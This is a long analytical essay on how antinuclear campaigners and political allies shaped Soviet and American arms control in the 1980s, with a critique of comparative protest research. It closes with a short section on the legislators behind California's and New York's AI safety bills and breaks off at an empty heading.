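In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States to do the same. American campaigners had been asking for this, including the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group that had appealed to both leaders for a *Simultaneous Test Ban* (1985). The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom Zubok quotes, gives the international disarmament movement credit for the idea of the moratorium and "especially for its continuation" after Washington refused to join. Abrams, reviewing Evangelista's book, is slightly more cautious and attributes the moratorium at least partly to outside individuals and groups.

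Continuing the moratorium is stronger evidence than announcing it, since any government can announce a pause for publicity. Gorbachev kept his going for more than a year and a half while the Americans tested, repeatedly refusing his own weapons designers. His advisers wanted the Western freeze movement to support the moratorium. Zubok suspects that they were manipulating the movement to some extent, but they would not have bothered if it didn't matter.

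American officials said they could not trust a test ban because they could not verify one. Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to solve the same problem in 1963. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that Moscow would now let foreigners put seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already promoting a plan to monitor both countries' test sites.

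On 28 May 1986 the group and the Soviet Academy agreed to set up three stations around the main test site in each country. The purpose, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to show that "verification is not an obstacle" to a moratorium or a ban. Within weeks, seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, had placed about a dozen instruments in the hills of Kazakhstan, giving private citizens the kind of access that governments had failed to negotiate for decades. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called the installation the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

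Velikhov said that Soviet scientists would take their own equipment to Nevada later that year, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. But this was a private exchange, and the US government made no matching offer and did not stop testing. Van der Vink and Paine, writing about the test ban negotiations of the 1980s, argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties of seismic monitoring because they wanted the tests to continue. If so, better seismometers could answer their stated objection without changing why they opposed a ban.

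The moratorium therefore failed in its main purpose, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. The stations probably changed Soviet habits more than they changed American policy. In September 1986 Moscow accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces for the first time, and the following March it proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, which was more than Washington wanted. Other things were also pushing Gorbachev towards openness by then, so nobody can say how much the seismologists contributed.

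### The General Staff's plan for abolition

The Soviet military, not the activists, drafted the plan to abolish nuclear weapons, though it looks like the activists' greatest success. According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was already working on it in the spring of 1985 with help from a few military experts. He confided in Georgy Kornienko, a senior diplomat. Both men were establishment figures who distrusted much of new thinking. They had a draft by the middle of the summer but held it back until the Geneva summit, which convinced Gorbachev that Reagan really wanted abolition. A general then took it to Gorbachev, who was on holiday by the Black Sea.

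Gorbachev published the plan on 15 January 1986. In its first stage, the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons and eliminate medium-range missiles in Europe. Starting in 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would scrap short-range weapons and stop testing. They would eliminate their remaining weapons between 1995 and the end of the century.

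The planners had their own reasons for proposing this. Studies by the General Staff in 1968 and 1972 had found that a nuclear war in Europe would ruin the Soviet army's plan for a rapid advance. Doctrine called for 150 kilometres a day, but troops crossing radioactive ground would cover less than 50, and most would die of radiation sickness. Without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in tanks and men, and the Americans would have to take their new missiles out of Europe.

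Gorbachev's spokesman later said the drafters thought there was almost no chance the Americans would accept. As with Perle's zero option, officials wrote a sweeping proposal expecting a refusal, and a leader who believed in it took it literally. Gorbachev may also have seen a tactical advantage, because generals who had endorsed abolition could hardly object to smaller cuts.

Chernyaev's view of the plan changed over the years. Three days after the announcement, he wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs", but in his memoirs he dismissed the plan as mostly military propaganda. The diary is better evidence of what Gorbachev's staff believed at the time, though the memoirs may be a more accurate account of what the generals intended.

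Gorbachev took parts of the abolition proposal he brought to Reykjavik from the plan that a marshal and a diplomat had prepared. This weakens Abrams's claim that the proposal did not reflect the creative thinking of the defence and foreign ministries. Antinuclear campaigners can claim a less direct part in the proposal, because they had helped make abolition respectable and gave the proposal an audience in the West. Gorbachev also said that he knew the scientific work on nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from burning cities would darken and chill the earth. But on the available evidence, Reagan did more than any activist to persuade the drafters that the time was right.

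Reagan's reply on 22 February addressed only medium-range missiles. Apart from West Germany's, almost all allied governments opposed abolition, as did most of Washington. Gorbachev asked visiting congressmen why nobody would "catch Gorbachev at his word" if they thought he was bluffing.

### Separating the missiles from SDI

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had offered to remove the medium-range missiles only as part of a package that also covered strategic weapons and limits on SDI, so the offer failed when the package did. Four months later, the Politburo agreed to negotiate on the missiles separately. Unusually good records survive of how it reached that decision.

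Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had objected to Khrushchev's tests, was among those who argued for the change. Gorbachev had just let him return from internal exile. At an international forum in Moscow in early 1987, Sakharov called for quick progress on arms control, even if that meant a separate deal on medium-range missiles. He had privately told von Hippel and another American, Jeremy Stone, much the same. The KGB recorded that conversation and had it translated for Gorbachev, according to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*. The Bukovsky Archive's *March 1987*, a catalogue of Soviet documents, lists the covering note to Gorbachev under 1 January.

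The historian Frances FitzGerald credits Sakharov's speech with breaking the deadlock. Savranskaya and Blanton disagree, because the internal papers suggest that other people were responsible. In the first week of February, a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy organisation, had visited Moscow. It included Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, both former secretaries of state. The visitors told Akhromeyev that talks would make no progress unless Moscow separated the issues, and that they opposed abolishing nuclear weapons.

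On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies in the leadership, sent him a long memorandum about the visit. It concerned American politics more than Soviet security. Yakovlev argued that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and the right was strong, so only a dramatic offer could produce a treaty before Reagan left office. He added that the Soviet Union was about to resume testing, which would damage its new image in Europe, and that a big initiative would make up for the damage.

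The Politburo met the next day, the day of the first test. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) records Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggesting that they "tear the SS-20s from the package", though he called it a step backwards. Gorbachev described the concession at this meeting as a response to world opinion. Gromyko's successor, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that they had to restore trust among Europeans after the test. According to the National Security Archive (2019), both men followed Yakovlev's memorandum closely, and Gorbachev had probably settled the matter before the meeting.

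Wittner takes Gorbachev's remark as evidence of the movement's influence, and it is, but the influence was indirect. The leaders were worried about an audience that activists had helped to create, and whose approval the leaders had won by not testing. They were not carrying out a demand from the activists themselves. Ending the moratorium was politically damaging, and they made a concession on missiles to offset the damage. Although the moratorium achieved nothing in Washington, it may have helped to bring about the INF Treaty.

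Velikhov and Sagdeev contributed more directly. They doubted that SDI could work, and by early 1987 Gorbachev was much less afraid of it. He had asked the Politburo in March 1986 whether they should "just stop being afraid of the SDI", but he took almost another year to act on the idea.

### Economic strain, Chernobyl and the Pershings

Many historians would start with the economy instead. *Explaining the End of the Cold War* (Suri, 2002) describes slowing growth, food shortages and a widening gap in computers and microelectronics, all of which made a race in missile defences unattractive. Gorbachev writes that military spending took 25 to 30 percent of national output in some years. He also recalls that when oil fell to 12 dollars a barrel, the country lost two thirds of its oil export revenue. In October 1986 he warned colleagues that the Soviet Union was sure to lose a new round of the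 arms race.

Economic strain helps explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, but it explains his first steps less well. After Reykjavik he assured the military that he would not touch its budget, and in 2021 he regretted missing the chance to cut it sharply in those years. Zubok dates the serious budget pressure to the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty. Zubok gives more weight to domestic reform, because Gorbachev wanted to open up Soviet society and could not easily do that while telling people they lived in a besieged fortress. A different leader could also have responded to an economic crisis by keeping the missiles and squeezing consumers harder.

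The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 came too late to explain the moratorium, the abolition plan or Velikhov's offer six months earlier to admit seismologists. But the accident showed the leadership, on a small scale, what a nuclear war would mean. In July Gorbachev complained that nothing had been ready, neither civil defence nor medical services, and that there were not even enough dosimeters, which measure a person's exposure to radiation (Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session, 1986). IPPNW's doctors had been making that argument for years. Shevardnadze said the disaster "tore the blindfold from our eyes", and the Soviet press began to debate nuclear dangers openly.

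A treaty on medium-range weapons came first because Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II missiles. The missiles could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Gorbachev called them "a gun pressed to our temple". American experts thought the Soviets exaggerated the danger, but Soviet leaders never believed them. Much of the Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed this threat, even though the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846.

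Whoever became general secretary in 1985 would have faced all of these pressures. Holloway quotes Shakhnazarov's guess that if the Politburo had chosen someone from the old guard, such as Viktor Grishin or Grigory Romanov, the Soviet Union might have reformed its economy on Chinese lines and continued the arms race. That guess may be too pessimistic about arms control. Even the Politburo's conservatives wanted talks with Washington and backed Gorbachev's early steps, so another leader might well have signed an agreement. But Grishin seems unlikely to have accepted cuts more than twice as large as the American ones, or to have let Californians do seismic monitoring at Semipalatinsk.

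### Tracing a researcher's ideas from Bonn to Moscow

*Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026) tries to trace the influence of Lutz Unterseher, an independent defence researcher in West Germany, and shows how difficult it is to prove this sort of influence. Unterseher designed what he called confidence-building defence, an arrangement of troops and weapons that could stop an invasion but not carry one out. He also thought that one side could make the first cuts on its own and invite the other to follow. Knight hopes to explain a decision about conventional forces. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and six tank divisions from Eastern Europe and rearrange the remaining forces for defence.

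In January 1987, an attaché at the Soviet embassy in Bonn invited Unterseher to lunch and asked for his unpublished papers. Unterseher guessed correctly that the man worked for the KGB, but gave him the papers anyway. In Moscow, Kokoshin was studying the same subject. He told Evangelista in a 1990 interview that he was interested in the Western debate, and Evangelista concluded that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced Kokoshin. In 1988 Kokoshin and a Soviet general published an article whose notes mentioned West German specialists who favoured unilateral steps. Kokoshin worked under Arbatov, who had access to Gorbachev.

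Each of these links is plausible. The interview with Kokoshin is good evidence for the middle of the chain, but the evidence for the two ends is weaker. Knight does not know who in Moscow asked for the papers. He suggests it was Kokoshin, the diplomat Lev Mendelevich, or both. Mendelevich had collected such literature as ambassador to Denmark. Knight found no clear evidence that Kokoshin briefed Gorbachev, and he says he is imagining it when he describes Arbatov using Unterseher's diagrams to reassure Soviet officers.

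Even a complete chain would not show that Unterseher changed the decision. Knight acknowledges that Gorbachev had already decided to cut military spending and bring troops home. Several other Westerners were proposing defensive armies, and Kokoshin was also promoting the ideas of a Soviet general of the 1920s who had favoured defensive strategy. Knight later became Unterseher's collaborator and good friend, which is partly why he chose the case. He can reasonably claim only that Unterseher helped Soviet specialists work out how to do something their leader already wanted. Showing that Unterseher did more would require evidence such as a memorandum to Gorbachev containing details that only Unterseher had proposed.

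The February 1987 decision comes closer to that standard. Yakovlev's memorandum survives, and Gorbachev repeated its arguments to the Politburo the next day. The transcript of Sakharov's conversation falls between the two cases, because we know that the KGB prepared it for Gorbachev but not that it changed his mind.

### Few ways in, and quick results

Outsiders seem to have had so much influence in Moscow partly because so few people made decisions there. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, argues that a centralised state gives outside campaigners few ways in, but can adopt their ideas quickly once they win over the leader. Velikhov needed to persuade only Gorbachev. Campaigners can approach a more open state more easily, but it acts more slowly. American freeze campaigners could talk to hundreds of members of Congress and win a vote in the House, but could not make the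 president negotiate a freeze.

The decision to give up the Oka missile, which NATO called the SS-23, shows how fast the Soviet system could move. In April 1987 Secretary of State Shultz asked Gorbachev to include it in the INF Treaty. The Soviet military said its range was 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum of 500. Akhromeyev would normally have attended the discussion, but Gorbachev and Shevardnadze did not invite him until they had agreed to the request. Akhromeyev's colleagues were furious, and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". Savranskaya and Blanton found papers showing that specialists knew the Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres, which supported the American case for including it.

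On 28 May a West German amateur pilot, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, who knew little about arms control and seemed unlikely to resist. Courts tried more than 150 officers. When military men kept complaining about the Oka, party officials threatened them with disciplinary action. No American president could have treated the Joint Chiefs this way. The Soviet Union destroyed all 239 Oka missiles.

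The same concentration of power had also helped drive the arms race. A former party official told American interviewers that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had decided by themselves to deploy the SS-20s, under pressure from the missile factories and without consulting experts. Evangelista explains why an idea becomes policy quickly once a leader accepts it, but his argument gives no assurance that the leader will accept a good idea.

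After 1989, as Gorbachev loosened the party's control, Soviet and foreign campaigners could speak and organise much more freely. Evangelista finds that they also became less effective, because the leader they had persuaded could no longer make the government obey. Chernyaev describes an example from late 1990. After the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, its generals claimed that the limits did not cover the naval infantry's weapons. Gorbachev told his defence and foreign ministers to settle the matter in two days, but it took eight months and a complaint from President Bush.

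### What outlasted Gorbachev

In August 1991 Yazov, the minister Gorbachev had picked for his docility, joined a coup against him. The coup failed, but Gorbachev's authority did not recover, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union no longer existed. New thinking ended as an official doctrine when he left office. Zubok, writing around the turn of the century, noted that Russia's new military doctrine allowed it to use nuclear weapons first, even against a conventional attack. Holloway was a little more hopeful. He observed that Russians associated the phrase "new thinking" with a leader many of them blamed for a catastrophe, but that the government had not gone back to treating world politics as a class struggle.

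The cuts in weapons lasted longer than the doctrine. Gorbachev and Bush signed the START treaty in July 1991, three weeks before the coup. It limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads, down from about 12,000 for the United States and about 10,000 for the Soviet Union in 1985. Later agreements reduced deployed warheads to roughly 1,700 each, according to the Arms Control Association. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

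The INF Treaty lasted almost 28 years after Gorbachev's fall. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, gave six months' notice the following February, and let the treaty lapse on 2 August 2019. By then nobody in power in either country was strongly committed to it. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, but its end left both free to build new ones.

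The 1963 test ban, by contrast, is still in force. Kennedy won his generals' consent by promising to continue underground testing, which made the treaty much weaker but gave the military little reason to oppose it. Gorbachev got a far more ambitious agreement by bypassing his generals, many of whom never forgave it. Their resentment probably did not end the INF Treaty on its own, since Russia's quarrel with the West had many other causes and the United States was the one to formally withdraw. But it left the treaty with few defenders in the military after Gorbachev lost power.

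## What comparative studies find about protest and allies

Political scientists have looked beyond single cases such as the test ban and the INF Treaty. They have compared many movements across countries and decades to see whether policy changed more often when protesters had powerful allies. The most relevant work is by Marco Giugni of the University of Geneva, because it includes the peace movement of the 1980s.

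### Direct, indirect and joint effects

Early researchers looked for the causes of success inside movements. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) describes how William Gamson compared 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and concluded that centralised groups with a single demand did best. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that organisation and tactics made no difference. He thought success depended on whether the country was in crisis. Researchers then paid more attention to a movement's surroundings, including its allies in government.

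Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, distinguishes three models of how a movement might change policy. In the direct-effect model, it does so by its own strength. In the indirect-effect model, it first wins over politicians or the public, who then change the policy. In the joint-effect model, protest changes policy only when it coincides with the presence of allies, favourable public opinion or both.

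Allies matter in both the indirect and joint models, but the timing differs. If campaigners turned Gorbachev against nuclear weapons and he later cut them, that was an indirect effect. If Kennedy already wanted a test ban but could get one only because fallout had alarmed the public, that was a joint effect. A movement that believes in indirect effects should focus on persuading politicians, while one that believes in joint effects should make sure it can still hold large protests when a sympathetic leader takes office.

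### Protest and policy in three countries

Giugni tested the models on ecology, anti-nuclear-power and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland from 1975 to 1995. The peace movements included the campaigns against nuclear weapons. He counted protests in one newspaper per country, according to the University of Geneva's *Social Protest and Policy Change*, a summary of his 2004 book. He used only the Monday issues, plus the Sunday issues of the New York Times. The Loop's *Small-scale social movements don't make news, but can influence higher education policy* points out that national newspapers pick up local protests that international datasets may miss. However, one or two issues a week will still miss many protests.

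For the United States, he measured allies by the Democrats' share of seats in Congress and by the number of public statements in which politicians supported a movement's aims. He measured public opinion by poll results, such as the share of Americans who thought defence spending was too high. He measured policy mostly by budgets. For the peace movement he used defence's share of government spending, and for nuclear power he used electricity output and construction permits. He then checked whether policy moved in the movement's direction a year later.

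In *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, Giugni and Yamasaki (2009) summarise Giugni's results for nine combinations of country and movement. Protest alone had an effect in two of the nine, and protest with allies had an effect in three. Protest, allies and favourable opinion together had an effect in three of the six combinations for which Giugni had enough data. He found no indirect effects. Peace movements had no effect under any model. Giugni had expected this because peace movements challenge what governments regard as core interests and because other countries limit what any one government can do.

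Joint effects were therefore the strongest, but only slightly, and the American figures are reason to doubt even that difference. Giugni measured the joint effect of protest and allies by multiplying the number of protests by the Democratic share of seats. But that share only ranged from 47 to 66 percent, while the number of peace protests ranged from 0 to 71 a year, so the product depends almost entirely on the number of protests. For defence spending, the coefficient (a measure of how closely two things move together, with zero meaning no relationship) is 0.45 both for protests alone and for protests multiplied by seats.

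Giugni found that ecology protests alone had almost no relationship with the federal environment budget (a coefficient of 0.02), but protests multiplied by politicians' supportive statements had a stronger one (0.48). However, the statements alone had a coefficient of 0.37, and Giugni did not test whether the combination added anything beyond protests and statements separately. He explains that his data series, which covered about twenty years, were too short for more complicated models.

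The positive 0.45 for defence spending means that spending tended to rise after peace protests, but the protests may not have caused the increase. Reagan's military build-up prompted protests and then continued for several years, so protest and spending would have risen together even if neither protesters nor their allies had any influence on the budget. Politicians also made more statements in favour of peace after peace protests, but those statements had no detectable effect on spending. The House members who voted for the freeze and then for the MX fit this pattern.

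### Thirty cases coded yes or no

Giugni and Yamasaki reanalysed the same data using a different method, qualitative comparative analysis. The researcher describes each case with a few yes-or-no answers and looks for the combinations that go with a given result. If policy changed both when the public was favourable and when it wasn't, with everything else the same, the researcher leaves public opinion out of the explanation. The method can find several combinations that lead to the same result, which an average would hide.

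They had 30 cases. Each was a period in which one movement in one country protested much more than usual, or much less. There were 14 peaks and 16 lulls. For each they recorded whether public opinion was favourable, whether the movement had strong allies, and whether policy had clearly changed two years later, or five years later for nuclear power. This is how they coded the American peace movement at the height of the freeze campaign:

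| Factor | Measure | US peace movement, 1981–83 | Cutoff | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protest** | Protests in the New York Times | Far more than usual | Clearly above the movement's average | Present |
| **Public opinion** | Share who thought defence spending was too high | 31 percent | 40 percent | Absent |
| **Allies** | Democratic share of seats × effective number of parties | 57 × 2.0 = 114 | 127 | Absent |
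| **Policy change** | Defence's share of government spending | No clear shift in the movement's direction | A clear shift after two years | Absent |

The "effective number of parties" counts parties but gives small ones less weight. It is about 2 in the United States and was between 5 and 7 in Switzerland. Giugni and Yamasaki multiplied an ally's share of seats by this number because, they argue, a party with half the seats in a two-party system is about as powerful as one with a quarter of the seats in a four-party system. This is reasonable up to a point, but with a cutoff of 127, Democrats needed 63.5 percent of the seats to count as strong allies, although a simple majority can pass a bill in the House. In the same years, the Swiss left counted as a strong ally with 26 percent, because 26 times 5.5 is 143.

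Giugni and Yamasaki set the cutoff for strong allies at 127 without a theoretical reason. They looked at how the scores were distributed and picked a number that avoided contradictions, meaning cases with the same combination of factors but different results. This makes the findings look tidier than they would with a cutoff chosen in advance. When they grouped the cases by country instead of by movement, they used 121 for the United States and Italy and 152 for Switzerland. The Swiss peace movement of 1989 to 1991 scored 150, so it counts as having strong allies when cases are grouped by movement but not when they are grouped by country.

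The opinion code is just as fragile. Many supporters of the freeze also wanted a stronger military, so a question about defence spending makes public opinion look unfavourable. One could defensibly code the freeze campaign as having both public support and strong allies, since the House passed its resolution. But the case would then meet every condition of the joint-effect model without a policy change, contradicting the case of the Swiss movement of 1989 to 1991, the only peace movement in the data that had protest, favourable opinion and allies together and saw policy change.

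Reagan could not count as an ally at any cutoff, because the measure covers only seats in the legislature, and in the United States only Democratic ones. It therefore leaves out presidents, foreign leaders and Republicans such as Mark Hatfield. The years 1987 to 1989, when Reagan signed the INF Treaty and got it through the Senate, appear as a period of little protest, favourable opinion, no strong allies and policy change. The policy change recorded is a shift in the defence budget, not the treaty itself. A treaty that scrapped thousands of missiles without saving much money would not have counted as policy change.

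Giugni and Yamasaki acknowledge part of this problem. They write that an ally in their analysis is a party that might support the movement, whether or not the two have an actual alliance. This definition is much looser than the one Farah took from Giugni's other work.

### Testing the joint-effect conclusion

Giugni and Yamasaki conclude that protest never changes policy on its own and that their results support the joint-effect model. But their comparison of movements gives little support to the model's claim about allies. They find six combinations of factors that led to policy change. Strong allies were absent in three, and in two others allies were present but protest was low. Only one combines protest with allies, and it describes a single case, the Swiss peace movement of 1989 to 1991.

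A simple count from their tables points the same way. Of the 14 peaks of protest, five came when the movement had strong allies, and policy changed after one of those. It changed after four of the nine that came without strong allies. These numbers are far too small, and the cutoff too arbitrary, to show that allies do harm. In the ecology cases, for example, the "absence of allies" is in the formula only because one American campaign, from 1975 to 1977, had allies and failed. But these cases do not support the conclusion that protesters need allies in the legislature.

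The claim that protest alone is never enough also fails on the article's own coding. Ecology movements in Switzerland in 1985–86 and the United States in 1987–90 had neither favourable opinion nor strong allies, yet policy changed both times. The cutoff for favourable opinion was 63 percent, but 54 percent of the Swiss and 58 percent of Americans wanted more environmental spending, which most people would call favourable. The claim would then hold, with public opinion rather than allies as the helpful factor in both cases. It does hold for nuclear power and peace, where policy did not change in any of the three cases in which protest had no other support.

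Italy seems to fit the joint-effect model best, but that result depends on what looks like a coding mistake. As coded, policy there changed only when protest, opinion and allies were all present. The table for Italy lists the 1986 campaign against nuclear power as having allies, although it scored 94.5 on that measure, well below the cutoff of 121. Correcting the entry removes allies from the Italian formula and leaves protest and opinion.

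The article itself describes that campaign as lacking allies at first. Almost all Italian parties supported nuclear power until the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. Most then switched sides, and the Christian Democrats followed just before a referendum in 1987, hoping to make the vote matter less. The movement gained its allies within months because of an accident abroad and a vote that was already scheduled. Coding the campaign as "allies absent" reflects the parties' initial positions but leaves out the change that decided the outcome.

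### Nuclear power in eighteen countries

In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb examines campaigns against nuclear power in 18 wealthy democracies before Chernobyl. He objects to Giugni's measure of their success, the amount of nuclear electricity a country produces, because it leaves out planned reactors that were never built. Switzerland got 37 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and Canada 12 percent, but the Swiss movement had been far more successful. Kolb therefore estimates how many reactors each country had intended to run and what share it cancelled or closed. The share was zero in France, Britain and Japan, 34 percent in Germany, 40 percent in the United States and 100 percent in five small countries, including Denmark and Austria.

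Conflict among political elites was the best predictor of cancellations. Kolb scored it from 0 to 3 by the parties' positions, and its correlation with the share cancelled was 0.63. The correlation for movement strength was only 0.34 and was not statistically significant. The product of the two scores had a correlation of 0.52, lower than that of elite conflict alone. Kolb takes this as evidence for the indirect-effect model, in which protest divides the elites and the division stops the reactors. For countries that already had nuclear programmes, he found some support for a joint effect of strong movements and open institutions, such as referendums and independent courts.

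The correlations would look the same if politicians had split over nuclear power for their own reasons and protest had done very little. Kolb admits that only research over time could show that protest came first. His score for elite conflict also overlaps with the result it is supposed to explain. A country gets the top score if a major party opposes new reactors or wants to abandon nuclear power, which also makes the country more likely to cancel reactors. The overlap isn't complete, since Sweden has the top score and cancelled only 7.6 percent.

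Kolb's comparison of France and Germany is more convincing, because he gives their movements the same score for strength. In July 1977 at least 40,000 people demonstrated against a reactor at Malville in France, and the protest ended in violence. The French parties remained largely committed to nuclear power, and the government changed nothing. In Germany, violent clashes at Brokdorf in late 1976 put the issue on the national agenda, and state branches of both governing parties began to turn against nuclear power. The courts had rejected every lawsuit while the parties agreed, but now they ordered construction to stop at several sites. One court asked how it could determine the public interest when politicians could not define it. The authorities issued no construction licences between July 1977 and July 1982. The order of events here supports the indirect-effect model, since the protests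 came before most of the split among politicians.

Austria shows how much an ally can matter when the public is evenly divided. In 1978 the ruling Social Democrats called a referendum on opening a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, expecting to win. The conservative opposition officially took no side, but most of its leaders, including the chairman, argued publicly for a no vote. The no side won with 50.47 percent. Kolb thinks the movement would very probably have lost without the conservatives, and the narrow margin supports that view.

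Kolb also found that movements did better at preventing a nuclear programme than at ending one. In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, campaigners organised before the country had built any commercial reactors, and all four countries gave up their plans. Governments that have already spent heavily are more reluctant to stop. Les AuCoin had said much the same about the MX. The comparison with weapons has limits, because Denmark could give up reactors without a rival power's agreement.

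### Newer research

More recent studies use better methods to isolate the effect of protest, but they mostly leave out allies. *Do protests work?*, a review by a donor to PauseAI US, excludes studies that only observe a correlation and concentrates on natural experiments. These use something unrelated to politics, such as the weather, that makes protests bigger in some places than in others. The review covers studies of the Tea Party, black protest in the 1960s and Black Lives Matter. Allies are harder to study this way because nothing comparable to the weather gives some movements a sympathetic president by chance. The closest substitute would be to compare movements whose candidate barely won an election with those whose candidate barely lost.

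*Social movements and public opinion in the United States* studies 14 American movements between 2017 and 2022 and finds that protests prompted a great deal of internet activity. This attention may help a movement get onto the agenda, but that is far from changing the law. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* reports that cities with large, sustained and well-organised Black Lives Matter protests adopted more police reforms, such as limits on the use of force. Those cities may already have had more sympathetic mayors and councils, so the correlation can't show how much the protests achieved on their own.

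Other writers assume that allies or access matter. *It takes more than mass protests to drive change* (2019), about research by Scott Ganz and colleagues on environmental groups' access to Congress, quotes a researcher who thinks Occupy Wall Street might have had more lasting results if organisations with access to the political system had taken up its cause. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 'Megaphone Paradox'* argues that protest works most reliably when it finds an "institutional hinge", such as an elite ally, a shaky governing coalition or a willing court. This commentary offers a plausible restatement of the joint-effect hypothesis but doesn't test it. Respondents to Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) disagreed about the importance of winning over elite allies, with one rating it moderately important and another extremely important. Farah's pooled results, which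 showed no strong link, remain the broadest evidence on the question.

### Applying the studies to the antinuclear cases

Giugni's finding that peace movements had no effect on policy does not settle the argument over the freeze and the INF Treaty, because his data could not have picked up the influence for which historians have the best evidence. Reagan adopted the zero option largely because of protests in Western Europe, but Giugni compared each country's protests with that country's own policy, so a march in Bonn could not count towards a decision in Washington. He also looked for results after one year, and the later reanalysis after two, whereas the zero option became American policy in 1981 and a treaty in 1987. His data begin after the 1963 test ban.

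Kolb's measure of success would suit some weapons better than a budget does. For the MX, it would compare the number of missiles the government planned with the number it deployed. But the result would depend on whether the comparison used Carter's plan or Reagan's. Kolb had the same problem with reactors. Belgium exceeded its nuclear plans by 324 percent when measured against a 1974 forecast, but by only 4 percent against a 1982 forecast.

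The studies are more useful for checking general claims about allies. The cases of Kennedy, Reagan and Gorbachev can't show by themselves that movements need a sympathetic leader, because all three were picked from cases that ended in an agreement. In the wider comparisons, some movements won without strong allies in the legislature, and some lost despite having them. Kolb's evidence suggests that open disagreement among politicians may help a movement more than the size of its friendliest party. The zero option, which came out of a dispute among Reagan's officials, fits that fairly well.

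## Legislators who sponsor AI safety bills

The congressional sponsors of the nuclear freeze took up a demand that campaigners had already put on local ballots. AI safety advocates had little public following when they found sponsors. Their best-known ally is Scott Wiener, a Democrat who sponsored AI safety legislation while representing San Francisco in the California Senate and won a seat in Congress in November 2026. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored a similar bill, lost his race for Congress that June. Several members of Congress have since proposed federal laws, some stronger than anything the two states passed.

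### Scott Wiener's two bills

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have required developers to have a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, after a delay, an outside auditor. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Advocates took part from the start. California lets outside organisations formally sponsor a bill, and the sponsors of this one included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, a youth-led group.

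The legislature passed SB 1047 that August over the objections of large AI companies and several California Democrats in Congress, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and where they were heading. He then convened a group of experts to advise on a better approach.

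Wiener later introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require an outside audit or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Because the companies write their own frameworks, the state mostly enforces rules they set for themselves.

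Other states made the same retreat. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that legislators had shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. It compared SB 53 with bills in New York and Michigan, all of which would have required major developers to publish their safety and security protocols. The New York and Michigan bills suggest that some state would probably have passed a transparency law without Wiener. But they followed SB 1047 and were partly a reaction to it, so he deserves a good deal of credit for putting the subject on the agenda.

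### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, who trained as a computer scientist, sponsored New York's RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a provision that SB 53 had dropped. It also set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

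New York's governors often negotiate changes to a bill before they sign it. In December 2025 Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn the RAISE Act into a version of SB 53. She largely succeeded. The final agreement dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Bores kept provisions for a new state office to oversee developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

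California's compromise had become a model for weakening New York's stronger bill. Newsom and Hochul could both say they had signed an AI safety law without having to defend a power to keep a product off the market. Wiener and Bores got what their governors would accept, which was less than they had asked for but more than any other state had.

Bores then ran for Congress in Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by AI investors and executives, named him as its first target. Some of its advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, and did not mention the RAISE Act. In June 2026 he lost a crowded Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

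### What the campaign groups spent

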